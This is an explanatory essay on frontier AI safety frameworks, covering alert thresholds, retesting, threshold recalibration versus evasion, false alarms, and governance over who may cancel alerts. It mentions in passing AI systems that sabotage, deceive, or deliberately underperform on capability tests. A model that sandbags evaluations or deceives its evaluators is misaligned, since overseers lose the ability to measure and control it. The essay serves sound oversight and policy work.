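A developer can use the cost-ratio rule from the decision-theory example to set the probability at which each response begins. Suppose monitoring costs 2% as much as the harm it would prevent if the model were dangerous, restricting access costs 25% as much, and a pause costs the same as the harm. Monitoring is worthwhile above a probability of about 2%, restricted access above 20%, and a pause above 50%. In the example with three signals, the developer should already have been monitoring the model when the probability was 10%. It should pause if the signals are independent, but only restrict access if they repeat each other.

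Karnofsky argues that a company needs no tripwire for a risk it can deal with quickly and cheaply, because it can act as soon as the risk seems even somewhat plausible. Tripwires are for measures that are expensive or take a long time to prepare.

Anthropic's industry recommendations apply the same idea to the evidence a developer should provide. Once a widely used AI system could plausibly carry out serious sabotage, the developer should argue that it won't. At first the argument can be simple and rely mostly on what the system can't do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer should add monitoring, restrictions, and evidence that the system has no tendency to deceive.

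#### How quickly to act

The Frontier Model Forum's timings suggest how quickly a company could work through these steps. Automated comparisons take days, and tests of whether a model removes a specific obstacle for attackers take a few days to a couple of weeks. Threat simulations take longer. Some developers apply safeguards strong enough for the worst likely result and finish the detailed tests during a limited release.

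A deadline keeps an investigation from delaying action indefinitely. METR's template gives a company four weeks from the start of a full evaluation to confirm that its security matches the model's capabilities. If it can't, it must halt frontier development until it can. The Carnegie Endowment primer goes further and says a company should not even store a model that has a tripwire capability if it can't protect it, which likely means pausing development once there are warning signs.

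Retesting can also let a company escape an alert. Suppose a model sets off the alert in 80% of test runs. If the company may retest the model three times and a single clean result cancels the alert, it has a 49% chance of cancelling it. The company should instead combine the results of all the runs, and discard a run only for a fault that would have disqualified it whatever its score.

### When a company moves the alert threshold

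Google DeepMind may respond to an alert by moving the alert threshold if it judges that the risks are acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This could be a genuine recalibration or a way to avoid adding safeguards.

In the earlier example, the alert threshold is 50% and the critical level is 80%. Suppose a new model scores 55% and raises an alert, but a laboratory study then shows that people need the help of a model scoring 90%, not 80%, to do serious harm. The company moves the alert threshold to 60%, which keeps the 30-point buffer, and the model no longer sets off the alert. This is recalibration rather than evasion because the company moved the threshold in response to new evidence about the danger.

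If the company moves the alert threshold to 60% without any such evidence, the model passes, but the buffer shrinks to 20 points. At 5 points a month, that covers the four months between assessments but not the two more months needed to build safeguards.

Outsiders can look for other signs of evasion. A company that recalibrates honestly should sometimes lower its threshold, for example when progress speeds up or testers find a better way to elicit a model's capabilities. It should also have evidence that would justify the change even if no model were waiting for release. Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered Google's alert for cybersecurity, and Google kept reporting later models against an alert threshold, but readers can't apply these tests without the scores and the reasons for any changes.

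METR's template requires a committee to approve any change at least two weeks before it takes effect. The company must also publish the change upon adopting it and keep a record of earlier versions. These rules make a last-minute change harder but not impossible. A stricter rule would apply a raised threshold only to future models, so the model that set off the alert would still go through the full response. But a harmless model might then spend several weeks under restrictions because of a threshold that everyone now agrees was too low.

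### False alarms and missed warnings

If dangerous models are rare, most alerts triggered by a single signal will be false. Suppose 5 in every 100 models a company tests have the dangerous capability, and the company raises an alert when any of the three signals in the earlier table goes off. It will flag nearly all 5 dangerous models and about 26 harmless ones, so about five in six alerts will be false. If it waits for two signals, it will flag only about 3 harmless models, but it will miss about 1 of the 5 dangerous ones.

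The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers may prefer to flag too many models for further testing, because missing a harmful capability is worse than running an unnecessary test. This is reasonable when the first response to an alert is mild, such as a retest. If every alert stopped a training run, staff would have a strong incentive to dispute the alerts and might start to ignore them.

An alert threshold should go off before a model is dangerous, so finding that the model lacks the dangerous capability doesn't show that the alert was false. For example, the successors to Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed below the critical level for longer than Google DeepMind had feared, but that doesn't show the company was wrong to prepare. To judge an alert, a company should check whether the model that set it off was as close to the critical level as the alert implied.

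Companies also need to look for warnings they missed. If a company reviews only its false alarms, every review gives it a reason to make the trigger less sensitive. It could correct for this by fully assessing some models that did not set off the trigger. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may run studies outside their required schedule to check their assumptions about a threat, for example by measuring how much a model helps novices in a laboratory. Incidents can also reveal mistaken assumptions. Campos and colleagues suggest setting thresholds for harm after release, for example on the number of real cyberattacks that involve language models, in case the original risk estimate was too optimistic.

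### Tests that become targets

A score is less informative once a release depends on it. The developer then has an incentive to keep the score low and can do so without making the model safer, for example by putting less effort into elicitation, choosing a more favorable comparison or testing a version that refuses to answer. Removing dangerous material from the training data also lowers the score, but then the model may really have less of the dangerous ability.

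Comparing several tests can help tell these cases apart. If a model has become much better at science in general but worse at the biology questions used to decide its safeguards, the company should be able to give a reason, such as filtered training data. If there is no such explanation, testers should suspect refusals, a faulty test or deliberate underperformance.

Private questions are harder to target than public ones, but outsiders can't check them as easily. METR's template asks companies to publish two scores for each test. The "early warning threshold" is the score below which the company is confident that a model lacks the capability being tested. The "hazardous capability indicator" is the company's best estimate of how a model with that capability would score. The gap between the two scores is the company's buffer, so publishing both lets readers see how wide it is and whether the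 company later narrows it.

Developers can also register their methods, including the scoring rules and planned analysis, before a test begins. The Frontier Model Forum says this helps prevent them from adjusting the criteria afterwards to get the result they want. It adds that this may sometimes be undesirable because testers often discover flaws in a new test only while running it. Testers could still correct the flaws if they also reported the result under the original plan.

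### Who may override an alert

Someone must be able to cancel a false alarm, but the person responsible for releasing the model on time should not have that power. The Frontier Model Forum reports that most frontier developers keep their testers separate from the teams that build models, and may also keep them separate from the people who make the final decision. It recommends giving those decision-makers clear responsibility for accepting the remaining risk, so that no one can assume someone else has checked.

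Campos and colleagues propose a chief risk officer who challenges managers' decisions but does not make them, and oversight by the board and independent auditors. They warn that staff at each level have an incentive to pass on good news, so senior managers may hear only a small fraction of what they need to know. Sending alerts to the board or an auditor at the same time as to the managers would avoid some of this filtering.

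It is unclear who has this power at Google DeepMind. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a member of the GovAI team, points out that the company's framework doesn't specify who can block a release, what happens when internal teams disagree, or when the company will consult outside experts. The same people could therefore be responsible for launching a model, judging that it is far from the critical level, and moving the alert threshold.

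METR's template gives outsiders more control. An internal committee and a third-party organisation review each full evaluation and decide which capabilities the company can rule out. The company tells the third party as soon as a model reaches one of the early thresholds, so managers can't settle the matter privately. This works only if the reviewers have enough access and expertise to disagree with the company and don't depend on it for future work.

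Raising an alert should also be easier than cancelling one. Any tester could start the first response, which might be only a retest, while cancelling the alert would require written reasons from a named person outside the release team. A cancellation could expire when the model is given new tools or trained further, because the evidence behind it would no longer apply to the model in use.
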